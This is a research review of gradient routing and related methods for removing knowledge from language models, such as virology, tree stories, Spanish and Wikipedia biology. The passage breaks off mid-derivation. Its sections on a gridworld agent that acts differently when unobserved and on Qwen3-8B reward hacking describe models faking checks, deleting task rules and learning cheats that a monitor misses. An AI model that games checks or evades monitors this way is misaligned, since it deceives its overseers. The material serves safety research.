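The language model in the second experiment has 303 million parameters and was trained on educational web pages. The mask confined the gradients for the token " California" (with a leading space) to one dimension of the residual stream and left the gradients for all other tokens unchanged.

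To find out what that number represented, Cloud and colleagues looked at the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token by comparing its vector with the final residual stream. The vectors closest to the routed dimension belonged to " California", "California", " Californ", " Oregon", " Colorado", " Texas", " Florida", " Arizona", " Sacramento" and " Los". The researchers had routed only the first of these. The 300 closest tokens also included Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds, along with less obvious ones such as London, Kerala, "timeout" and "villain".

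Some of this spread would probably occur anyway. Tokens from similar contexts tend to have similar vectors in any language model, so a dimension that matters for California will usually matter for Oregon too. The spread is also a drawback for someone who wants to change only how the model handles California.

The researchers then steered the model by adding −30 to this one number after layer 10. The sign is negative because the token vectors happened to point in the negative direction. Four of the five steered samples mention California, two of them focusing on its wine, and the fifth is about the nervous system. None of the five unsteered samples mentions California. Steering an ordinary model usually requires finding, after training, a vector with a value for every dimension of the residual stream, whereas here the developer chose the location before training.

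The steering affected its target, though ten short samples are weak evidence. The steered text is often odd, and in one sample the model calls the California wine industry the third largest industry in Florida. But this small model's unsteered text is odd too, and without a measurement of fluency it is hard to say how much the steering degraded the text. The published samples use only one steering strength, so they don't show whether the effect grows smoothly with strength, even though strength is a single number that would be easy to vary.

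### Removing stories about trees

The most detailed experiment removes a subject from a 28-million-parameter model that learned from 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about a fifth of the total. Cloud and colleagues call the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA):

1. Expand: add 64 neurons to each of the first five feed-forward layers.
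2. Route: train the model from scratch, using the masks to send the learning from typical forget tokens mainly to the new neurons.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then repair the model by fine-tuning it on 64 stories from the retain data. Two steps or fewer were usually enough.

"Tree" never occurs in the retain data, and its updates to the old neurons had a weight of −0.75, so training pushed those neurons to predict it worse. "Bird" is about four times as common in the forget stories as in the others, and its weight comes to about 0.27. "Room" had a weight of 1, so it was trained as usual.

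The researchers compared ERA with three other methods. Data filtering trains a new model without the forget stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes a finished model so that forget stories produce scrambled activations while other stories produce the usual ones. The third method gives each layer one DEMix expert for forget stories and another for everything else, then deletes the forget expert after training.

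Each method was judged by how much it raised the loss on forget stories, and how much of that rise remained after retraining on 64 of them. With every forget story labelled, RMU caused the largest rise, but retraining undid most of it. Data filtering was the most resistant to retraining. ERA's forget loss after retraining was higher than RMU's, but ERA had also made the model worse in general, and the two were level after correcting for that. Applying RMU after ERA worked better than either alone.

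The ranking changed when some forget stories were unlabelled and so treated as retain data. ERA then removed more than any other method, even data filtering, which left the unlabelled forget stories in the training data. Deleting the DEMix forget expert improved predictions on forget stories, because the other expert had learned from many more stories, including the unlabelled ones.

A control model shows that routing was responsible. It was trained without routing but had the same extra neurons and went through the same deletion and repair, and the deletion had a negligible effect.

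After deletion, the model differs from one that was never trained on stories about trees. Cloud and colleagues gave several models the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree." A model trained without the forget stories wrote a fluent tale about an oak called Bob who goes shopping for thread. The ERA model continued with "So one day it got a yummy" and stayed garbled. Given an opening about a girl named Lily, the ERA model was mostly coherent, but it wrote "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", with a gap where "tree" would fit.

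That gap looks like suppression. The negative weights train the old neurons against the word "tree" while the new neurons learn to predict it, so deleting the new neurons could leave only the suppression behind. The researchers worried about this and compared the ERA model's loss with that of the model trained without forget stories. The ERA model's loss was higher on forget tokens that they had not routed and lower on routed tokens. Pure suppression should produce the opposite pattern, so deleting the new neurons did remove some wider knowledge, though the researchers call the measurement preliminary.

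ERA changes the target behaviour, and the change withstands some retraining. It does worse at preserving other behaviour, since the loss on retain stories rose as it routed more data. The experiment deletes all the new neurons at once, so it doesn't test partial removal.

### Virology in a larger model

In the fourth experiment, Cloud and colleagues applied the method to a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "COVID", "RNA", " virus" and " vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. They trained the model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, plus about half of the biology texts that WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, provides as forget data.

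After training, they deleted the 80 units in each layer, repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, and then tried to restore its virology knowledge with 20 steps on two of the WMDP texts. The table gives the loss in nats at each stage, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Text | Original | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
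| Virology without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deletion alone made the model worse on both virology and general text, and slightly more so on general text, so it fails the test of sparing other behaviour. Virology was affected more only after the repair and retraining, when the loss remained 0.182 above its original value on virology and 0.032 above it on general text. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens barely changed this result, so the model had not become worse only at those words.

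The remaining effect is small, and the model retains a good deal of virology knowledge. A rise of 0.182 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average, compared with about 3% less on general text.

The two recoveries are also hard to compare. The repair used about 4 million tokens of varied text, while the retraining used the same two documents repeatedly, so virology may have recovered less because its retraining was weaker. In a fairer version, the researchers retrained on the original mixture, which includes virology texts. General loss returned almost to its old value, while virology loss stayed about 0.1 nats above its old value. This suggests that the effect is real but smaller than the first comparison implied. Unlike the tree experiment, this one also had no unrouted model of the same size for comparison.

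Cloud and colleagues list sensitivity to settings as a major limitation. The tokens, target region and mask weights all affect the balance between removing the subject and keeping general performance. Their masks also don't depend on context, so the token " cell" trains the virology units even in a text about prisons. The researchers tried applying ERA to an already trained model, but it didn't work, which limits the method to developers who can afford to train from scratch.

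### An agent with two experts

The last of the 2024 experiments separates two behaviours. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid where two squares, DIAMOND and GHOST, end the episode. It should go to DIAMOND and avoid GHOST. At the start of each episode, each of these two squares has a set probability of being under oversight. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the trainer learns that it reached one of the two but not which.

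The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so ordinary rewards are unreliable. An agent that received −1 for an observed GHOST and +1 for any other ending learned to avoid GHOST under oversight. Without oversight, it walked to GHOST whenever GHOST was closer. Alex Turner (2024), who supervised the research, argues in a talk also called *Gradient Routing* for controlling where an unwanted ability develops instead of penalising it. A penalty may leave the ability in place and only teach the model not to show it where the penalty applies.

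Their agent has one expert for each square and a gate $\Gamma$ that mixes their outputs in each state $s$:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(s) = \Gamma(s)\,E_{\mathrm{DIAMOND}}(s) + \bigl(1-\Gamma(s)\bigr)\,E_{\mathrm{GHOST}}(s)$$

The agent earns the same reward for reaching the DIAMOND square or the GHOST square. If the trainer can see that the agent reached DIAMOND, only the DIAMOND expert learns from the episode, and an extra loss term trains the gate to choose that expert. Episodes where the trainer can see that the agent reached GHOST train the GHOST expert and the gate in the same way. Episodes without a label update both experts. After training, setting $\Gamma$ to 1 everywhere switches off the GHOST expert.

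The steered agent outperformed the other methods with oversight as low as 1%. At 5%, it matched methods that had six times as much. One of the other methods trained only on episodes with a known ending, and below 40% oversight it never learned the right behaviour, however long it trained. A comparison agent that could see every ending, but trained on fewer episodes, eventually did better than the steered agent. The steered agent rarely headed for GHOST, but it walked onto GHOST when that square lay on the shortest path to DIAMOND.

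This meets the first two tests fairly well in a very simple world. The gate can take any value between 0 and 1, so it could be used to test graded changes, but the main results use only the full switch. There was no further training after the switch.

The separation between the experts depended on the gate, which is part of the architecture, as well as on routing the gradients. When Cloud and colleagues kept the routing but fixed the gate at 0.5, the experts specialised early in training, but on average the difference between them later faded. With a trainable gate and no routing, the experts didn't specialise reliably.

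The researchers also distinguish between removing a capability and removing a disposition. Finding a path to GHOST is a capability, while choosing to follow it is a disposition. Capabilities are often hard to separate because useful and harmful behaviour rely on the same ones. For example, defending a computer system takes many of the skills needed to attack it. Dispositions may be easier to separate, but after one is removed, the rest of the network must act in situations the deleted part used to handle. Further training could fix the resulting mistakes, but it could also bring the unwanted disposition back.

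### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in training but violates the developer's intent. A developer can penalise attempts that a monitor flags as reward hacking, but the model may then learn the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. GRAFT avoids this by using the flags only to decide which adapter learns from each attempt.

Ward and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using an arithmetic puzzle. Given numbers such as 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the model must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns its solution and code to check it, and earns the reward if the check passes. The model can therefore cheat by writing a check that always passes, deleting the rule that each number be used once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detects only checks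 that always pass.

When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped writing fake checks but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought this model was honest. With GRAFT, the model wrote fake checks in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Once the researchers removed the forget adapter, it cheated in any form in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before this training began. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

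The same training without routing raised puzzle performance just as much, but the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one adapter was removed. So the gain in honesty came from the routing. The evidence that GRAFT outperforms other methods is weaker. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to cheat during training and removes it afterwards, did worse than GRAFT in the main experiment but equally well when only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

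### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

GRAFT doubles the strength of the update for flagged attempts to make up for the update that the retain adapter misses. Without doubling, the monitor would act as a hidden penalty: the model would learn flagged cheating more slowly than unflagged cheating, and so would drift towards cheating that the monitor misses.

The training algorithm scores each attempt against the average reward for the same prompt, and GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of that average. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the monitor flags two of the successful ones. With the usual average of 0.75, the unflagged success counts as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75. The retain adapter skips the flagged attempts, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. With GRAFT's average of 0.5, the remaining two attempts count as +0.5 and −0.5. The algorithm then divides every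 score by the spread of the rewards.

The form of the adapter matters as well. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA, a common kind of adapter that adds a correction to an existing weight matrix, separated the behaviours less well than added neurons. Their explanation starts with two unrestricted corrections to one matrix:

$$W' = W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

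The two corrections enter the calculation in the same way, so every unflagged attempt changes both equally. Real LoRA adapters restrict the corrections, which should weaken this effect but not remove it. Added neurons have their own incoming and outgoing weights, so they can develop differently. The same routing can therefore give a cleaner or messier separation, depending on the forward pass.

### What the forget adapter learned

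The forget adapter trained on puzzles also affected programming problems in a similar format. With both adapters on, the model cheated on 39.6% of one set of problems, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly copied the expected answers from the visible tests into its code, which it had no chance to do in the puzzles. The forget adapter had apparently learned a broader tendency to cheat, and removing it lowered the rate to 9.9%.

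Removing the forget adapter did not always help. Ward and colleagues tried five prompts that differed more from the training format. With four of them, the full model cheated about as often as the starting model, and removing the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some useful skill had ended up in the adapter, which also learns from honest attempts.

It is still unclear why GRAFT suppresses cheating that the monitor never flags. In the puzzles, a model that already earns full reward with fake checks gets no extra reward from another trick, so it rarely learns one. That can't explain results from a fixed set of examples, where the training data doesn't depend on what the model does. The forget adapter may also already make unflagged cheating likely, so that such attempts cause only small updates elsewhere. Absorption may contribute too, but the evidence for it here is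 weak.

The researchers used gradient routing to train Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of records of coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and a fifth of those were labeled. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, while the untrained model cheated on roughly 30% and a model trained without routing on roughly 80%. However, each method had only one training run, and most methods already produced cheating rates below about 5% without the instruction to cheat. A model that can't follow an instruction to look for loopholes might also be less useful for security testing.

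### When the separation fails

Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model show more of the weaknesses. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is and earns a small bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor misses "indeed", and the model trained with a penalty used that word constantly. Across the six tasks, models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with any other method, but they often learned the real task less well than models trained with a penalty. These runs also penalised flagged attempts while the forget adapter was off, so here the monitor had some influence on the reward.

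In a harder version of a sorting task, copying the unsorted list earned the model so much reward that it stopped sorting altogether. GRAFT doesn't change the rewards, so it had no correct answers to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it restored the incentive to sort.

The result also depends on which cheating the monitor misses. In an addition task with the same bonus words, the monitor normally catches any answer containing "indeed". When Ward and colleagues swapped the words it catches with those it misses, the GRAFT model's cheating rate rose from almost zero to about 60%. They chose simple monitors with known blind spots, and tasks in which penalties were known to fail. They did not test monitors that are themselves language models, whose mistakes would be harder to predict.

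## Does the localisation survive missing labels, removal and retraining?

No classifier can find every document about a dangerous subject in a large body of training text. Shilov and colleagues cite a published filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents. More than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A less strict filter would keep more useful text but miss more hazardous documents. Missed documents are also a problem for gradient routing, because unlabelled forget data can update every weight.

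### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues argue that absorption partly makes up for missing labels. It has three steps:

1. Labelled forget data trains the routed part to represent the subject.
2. When unlabelled text on the same subject comes up, the routed part helps to predict it, which lowers the loss.
3. The lower loss produces smaller gradients, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

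The four-weight network from the earlier worked example illustrates this numerically. Its forget unit $h_1$ and retain unit $h_2$ each initially contribute 0.5 to the output, and the target is 2. Four labelled steps with the parameter mask raise the output to 1.51 and leave the contribution of $h_2$ at 0.5. Suppose the same example then appears once without a label, so that the step updates every active weight. The table compares this case with two others.

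| State of $h_1$ when the unlabelled example appears | Error | Output without $h_1$ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by four labelled steps | −0.49 | 0.56 |
| Untrained | −1 | 0.63 |
| Switched off | −1.5 | 0.70 |

In the first case, $h_1$ also does most of the new learning. Its contribution rises by 0.11, while that of $h_2$ rises by 0.06. The gradient for each weight in a unit is proportional to the unit's other weight, so a unit whose weights have already grown learns faster. But $h_2$ still learns something, so absorption reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it.

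The second step works only if the routed part is active. DEMix's forget expert stays off for unlabelled documents, as in the last row of the table. Cloud and colleagues say this is why DEMix failed in the tree experiment when labels were missing.

### Spanish stories without labels

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 64-million-parameter model. They trained it on simple children's stories in English and their Spanish translations, about 1.2 billion tokens in all. Spanish was the forget data. They then moved a varying share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

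A model can do badly on Spanish for a trivial reason, such as giving every Spanish word a probability near zero. So before measuring the loss, the researchers trained a correction that shifts each token's score by a fixed amount. This fixes the trivial problem but can't teach the model how Spanish words fit together.

With data filtering, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, but with SGTM it fell much more slowly. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model did almost as badly on Spanish as a model that had never seen the language. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, about equal to that model's English after 80% of that model's training. The 2024 method did worse than SGTM on both languages at every error rate.

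The researchers also had the classifier mislabel some English stories as Spanish. For most combinations of errors, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering, and its advantage was largest when the classifier identified 40–80% of the Spanish stories. Filtering matched SGTM only when the classifier identified all of them. Since filtering also left the model better at English in most cases, a developer with perfect labels would do better to filter.

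### Leakage and scale

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much Spanish the retained weights had learned. For each SGTM model, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need in its training data to reach the same loss on Spanish. Leakage is that number as a share of the unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

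In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and ended up knowing as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. Its leakage was therefore about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses.

Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% when no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters leaked more. This suggests that routing works better in larger models, but the larger models also trained on more text. In addition, the forget part stayed at 64 hidden units per layer, so its share of the units fell from 12.5% to about 3% as model size increased.

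The leakage figures may also be too low, because the researchers left out the token correction here. Deleting the forget part can raise the SGTM model's loss for trivial reasons, and the ordinary models it was compared with had nothing deleted. An inflated loss makes the SGTM model look as if it learned from fewer Spanish tokens than it did.

### What the size of a gradient shows

If absorption is real, unlabelled Spanish text should mainly train the forget part. To test this, Shilov and colleagues took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels and ran test stories through it with no masks. They measured the size of the gradient in each part of the network, divided by the size of that part's weights.

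Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget part than in the retain part, and English stories did the opposite. The forget part also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. In the retain part, however, the gradients from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. This small difference is hard to reconcile with such low leakage, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

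The measurement also doesn't show which part changes more in total. The retain part has far more weights, so it can undergo most of the total change even if its relative gradient is smaller.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Ye trained four-layer transformers with four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then ranked each model's 20 components by gradient size and again by how much accuracy on longer lists fell when each was ablated. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversing, with an average correlation of 0.72, but poorly for sorting, with an average of 0.27. In one sorting run the correlation was −0.18.

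Redundancy explains part of the mismatch. Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant because others made up for their loss. Removing one of these components lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the single ablations predict. But that ratio compares removing the whole group with removing one component, so it would exceed 1 even if the individual effects added up.

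The two findings don't conflict, because Ye studied which components a finished model relies on, while Shilov and colleagues studied where new learning goes. But a large gradient in the forget part doesn't prove that the knowledge is there. Deleting the part is a stronger test, and the leakage figures are based on deletion.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues used their Wikipedia model, trained on 3.7 billion tokens. The forget data was every article that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers added no labelling errors, but the real labels already miss a lot of biology, such as the biology in articles on medicine or chemistry.

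They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

To make the losses easier to interpret, they fitted a curve, $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, to four ordinary models of different sizes, where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute. They used the curve to convert each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary training run with 38% less compute would have reached the same loss.

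| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept far more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The filters improved general knowledge because all the runs had the same length, so additional general articles replaced the ones removed. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge was small compared with an unfiltered model (Shilov and colleagues give it as 5% in one calculation and 6% elsewhere) and larger compared with a filtered model.

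The higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens and did not come from a few extreme failures. A second experiment, with military history as the forget data, gave similar results.

### What the model knew before the deletion

A developer might want to keep the whole model for trusted users and give everyone else the version without the forget part. The SGTM model above is badly suited to this because, even with its forget part in place, it had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. Labelled biology articles could train only the small forget part, which had little capacity to learn the subject.

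Deleting the forget part then cut the model's knowledge of biology from the equivalent of about 15% of ordinary training to about 1%. So the forget part held biology that the rest of the network lacked, but much of the final gap from ordinary training was biology the model had never learned.

Looser masking gave a more useful pair of models, because the full model was much more capable, although removal was somewhat weaker. In one variant, the forget part had 256 hidden units per layer, and all data could update the embeddings and the matrices that write the hidden units' results back to the residual stream. The penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

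### When the rest of the network depends on the removed part

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) raise a more basic objection to masking gradients. They wanted to remove text that a model had memorised word for word. Their training data contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. They divided the hidden units in each feed-forward layer into memory neurons, which learned only from the repeated stories, and general neurons, which learned only from the others.

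The model learned slowly and had a much higher loss on new stories than an ordinary model, even with all its neurons switched on. The repeated stories were good text, and the general neurons could learn nothing from them. Removing the memory neurons raised the loss on new stories further, and this increase grew as training went on.

Ghosal and colleagues call the cause co-adaptation. The memory neurons were active while the general neurons trained, so the general neurons adjusted to their output. Removing the memory neurons took away output that the general neurons had never learned to supply. For a simplified two-layer linear network, the researchers prove that deleting the memory neuron doesn't restore the network that training without the memorised example would have produced. Their analysis also predicts that the difference between the two networks grows with further training.

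Co-adaptation and absorption both happen because the rest of the network doesn't learn what the routed part already provides. This helps the developer when the routed part provides knowledge of virology, but if it provides some of the grammar, deleting it damages the whole model.

### Neurons that switch on for particular texts

The alternative from Ghosal and colleagues changes the forward pass instead of masking gradients. In their small model, 70% of the hidden units are shared and always on. The other 30% form a pool of "memorization sinks". Each text has an identifier that switches on a fixed selection of about 30% of the sinks whenever the text appears. The remaining sinks are off, so they receive no gradient. The shared units learn from every text.

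According to the researchers, memorised text collects in the sinks because other texts interfere with it less there. When a story appears in training, both the shared neurons and the story's sinks learn some of its exact wording. Before the story appears again, updates from thousands of other texts partly erase what the shared neurons learned. The sinks are active for fewer of those texts, so they keep more of the wording. Once the sinks can predict the story, its loss is low and the shared neurons receive little gradient from it. Patterns found in many texts remain in the shared neurons because other texts keep reinforcing them.

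This design also limits co-adaptation. Any given sink is off for most texts, so the shared neurons can't come to depend on it.

With the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. The ordinary model had learned the repeated stories almost perfectly. Removing the sinks raised the loss on those stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Removal was therefore incomplete. In the small model, the method still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but not when half were.

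### Does SGTM avoid this damage?

SGTM partly addresses co-adaptation by zeroing the forget weights when it trains on labelled retain data. In the Wikipedia run, it did this for only 10% of the articles outside biology, so the retain part could still have come to depend on the forget part while learning from the rest.

The results suggest that 10% was enough. After the deletion, the penalty on general knowledge was only about 5%, without any fine-tuning to repair it beyond the token correction. However, none of the variants that Shilov and colleagues compared removes only the zeroing step. The small size of the forget part may also have limited the damage. The closest evidence comes from Ward and colleagues, whose models did very badly in some toy tasks without a similar step.

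SGTM is a weaker answer to the complaint that separated parts can't learn from each other's data. Its penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter, which excluded the biology articles from training. Some of the difference may be biology from medical articles that the forget part absorbed and the deletion then removed, and some may be useful learning that the masks prevented, but the published figures are not enough to distinguish these effects.

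Shilov and colleagues also tried a version that resembles memorization sinks by letting all data update the attention heads and the output matrix of each feed-forward layer. It did better on other subjects but had a worse overall trade-off than either SGTM or filtering. Unlike memorization sinks, this version didn't select neurons separately for each text, so the experiment didn't test the sinks themselves.

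### A switch for every Wikipedia article

A later design assigns sinks according to the source of each text. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article's title determined which 100 sinks it used.

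There aren't enough neurons to give every article its own, so each article has its own combination of 100 sinks in each layer. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share on average only 1.25 sinks per layer.

The researchers switched an article off by activating the sinks of the most similar article instead. The model kept facts that appear in several articles and lost most of those found in only one. A model trained without the article could usually also predict the single-article facts that survived. On four standard benchmarks, the model with sinks averaged 0.560, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

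A developer must decide before training what counts as a source, and something must choose the right sinks when the model is used. For the second step, the researchers supplied the correct article in the main tests. Anyone who has the weights and knows the rule for choosing sinks could switch a removed article back on, unless the developer had permanently zeroed its neurons. Zeroing them would also remove about 1% of the sinks from every other article.

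### Can retraining bring the knowledge back?

To find out, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text, and measured how much biology text each model needed to reach the biology loss of a model trained on unfiltered data. They also tested RMU, the unlearning method that Cloud and colleagues compared with routing in the tree experiment.

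| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU left most of the knowledge in place. The SGTM model needed seven times as much biology text as the RMU model to recover. Models that had never trained on the biology articles needed about the same amount. For comparison, the original dataset contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology.

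But the SGTM model also started with a higher loss on general text, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, chosen to match SGTM's general loss. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, and was ahead of the strictly filtered model only for roughly the first 100 steps. Its biology loss fell faster at the start than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that the removal of some of the knowledge was only superficial.

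SGTM appears to resist retraining about as well as weak filtering does. That is a good result for a method that trained on every biology article, and it is evidence that little biology knowledge remained outside the deleted part.

The 2026 model with a separate combination of sinks for each source did similarly well. Ghosal and colleagues trained a version on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the sinks for the books switched off, it relearned the books at the same pace as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, ten steps of fine-tuning undid a standard unlearning method.

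### Harder to retrain than a filtered model

Training can make a model more resistant to retraining than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on educational web pages after removing the fifth of the text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which pushes the model to predict them worse. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it matched a model trained without filtering.

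At 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of PubMed text. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised this to 0.15 million, and suppression during training raised it to 2.09 million. Suppression also became more effective with size, requiring 3 times as many tokens as filtering at 113 million parameters and 20 times as many at 1 billion. It slightly worsened the largest model's results on general text and biology.

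The token counts can't be compared across studies because the subjects, texts and fine-tuning methods differed. A filtered model recovered after 0.10 million tokens here and after 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment.

If a model is harder to retrain than one trained on filtered data, missing knowledge can't be the only reason. Glarou and Jaggi trained their model to do badly on medicine, and fine-tuning has to undo that first. Cloud and colleagues did something similar by giving some forget tokens negative mask weights. So resistance to retraining doesn't by itself show that knowledge was confined to a removable part.

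### Removable modules at larger scale

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM, their method of routed modules, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They report a compute ratio, the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model matches ordinary training, and a lower ratio means the model performs worse on the subject.

In an 800-million-parameter model with complete labels, GRAM nearly matched filtering on both kept and removed subjects. When half the training data had no labels, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM runs every module on unlabelled data, as absorption requires. The researchers think absorption explains GRAM's advantage, but they haven't tested this directly.

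For comparison, the researchers also trained a core model without the sensitive data, froze it, and added a LoRA adapter for each subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM, so gradient routing isn't necessary to make a part removable. With half the labels missing, the adapters did no better than filtering, because the core had already learned from the unlabelled text. The adapters also tended to perform worse when several were switched on at once, while GRAM's modules worked well together.

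GRAM also allows graded control, which the 2024 experiments didn't measure. As the researchers scaled a module's output from 0 to 1, performance on that module's subject rose to the level of an ordinary model, while general performance didn't change.

In a smaller model trained on children's stories, GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. A short round of fine-tuning raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For an unlearning method applied after training, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost complete recovery.

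As the models grew, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods removed subjects more completely. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each size. At 5 billion, GRAM's result on the subject it was meant to keep also departed from the trend, which the researchers attribute to their settings. Larger models also resisted fine-tuning more. However, every model received the same amount of fine-tuning data, about half a million tokens per subject, which is a smaller fraction of a larger model's original training data.

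### Knowing the location without being able to delete it

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used gradient masks to plant information in known places in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training existing models on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and text about each group could update only a random 5% of the eligible weights assigned to that group. Ordinary text updated all the weights.

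The researchers then tried three existing unlearning methods and checked whether the weights that changed most were the ones that held the data, with 0.5 as the chance score and 1 as a perfect score. SimNPO, the method that best suppressed e-mail addresses in the smaller model, scored only 0.515. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, as one would expect. Yet the two were almost equally good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. This fits the earlier finding that edits in many different places can change a model's output.

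The location of the changes mattered more when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked again for the removed addresses. The model edited at the correct weights leaked the fewest addresses. But for phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO worked equally well.

These weights are a weaker kind of removable part than those in SGTM or GRAM. They are scattered through the network and were trained on ordinary text the whole time, and the model was never trained to work without them. The researchers changed them by further training but did not test deleting them.

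## What does splitting a transformer's state into separate streams do to its gradients?

Developers can also control gradients by changing the network's connections. Limiting what each component can read or write in the forward pass removes the matching gradient paths in the backward pass, without masks or labels.

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Clayton Kerce and Alexis Fox of the Georgia Tech Research Institute split the residual stream into two vectors of the same length. The token stream $T$ starts as the token embeddings, and the context stream $C$ starts at zero. The output layer predicts the next token from their sum.

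### Three rules for writing

Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Queries and keys come from $T + C$, so both streams affect which positions a head attends to. Values, the content that a head moves, come from $T$ alone. The feed-forward part takes $T + C$ as input.

The design has three modes, which differ mainly in where the results go. Below, $A_\ell$ is the attention output in layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the feed-forward output.

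| Mode | Token stream | Context stream |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One shared stream: $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + A_\ell + F_\ell$ | (same stream) |
| Token-factor | $T_{\ell+1} = T_\ell + A_\ell$ | $C_{\ell+1} = C_\ell + F_\ell$ |
| Frozen token stream | $T_{\ell+1} = T_0$ | $C_{\ell+1} = C_\ell + A_\ell + F_\ell$ |

Single-stream mode is an ordinary transformer, in which the values also come from the shared stream. In frozen mode, no layer can write to the token stream, so it holds the original embeddings through to the output, though the embedding weights still train.

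### Which gradient paths disappear

The weights $\theta_k$ of layer $k$ can affect the loss only through the two streams that leave that layer. The chain rule therefore gives their gradient as a sum of two terms:

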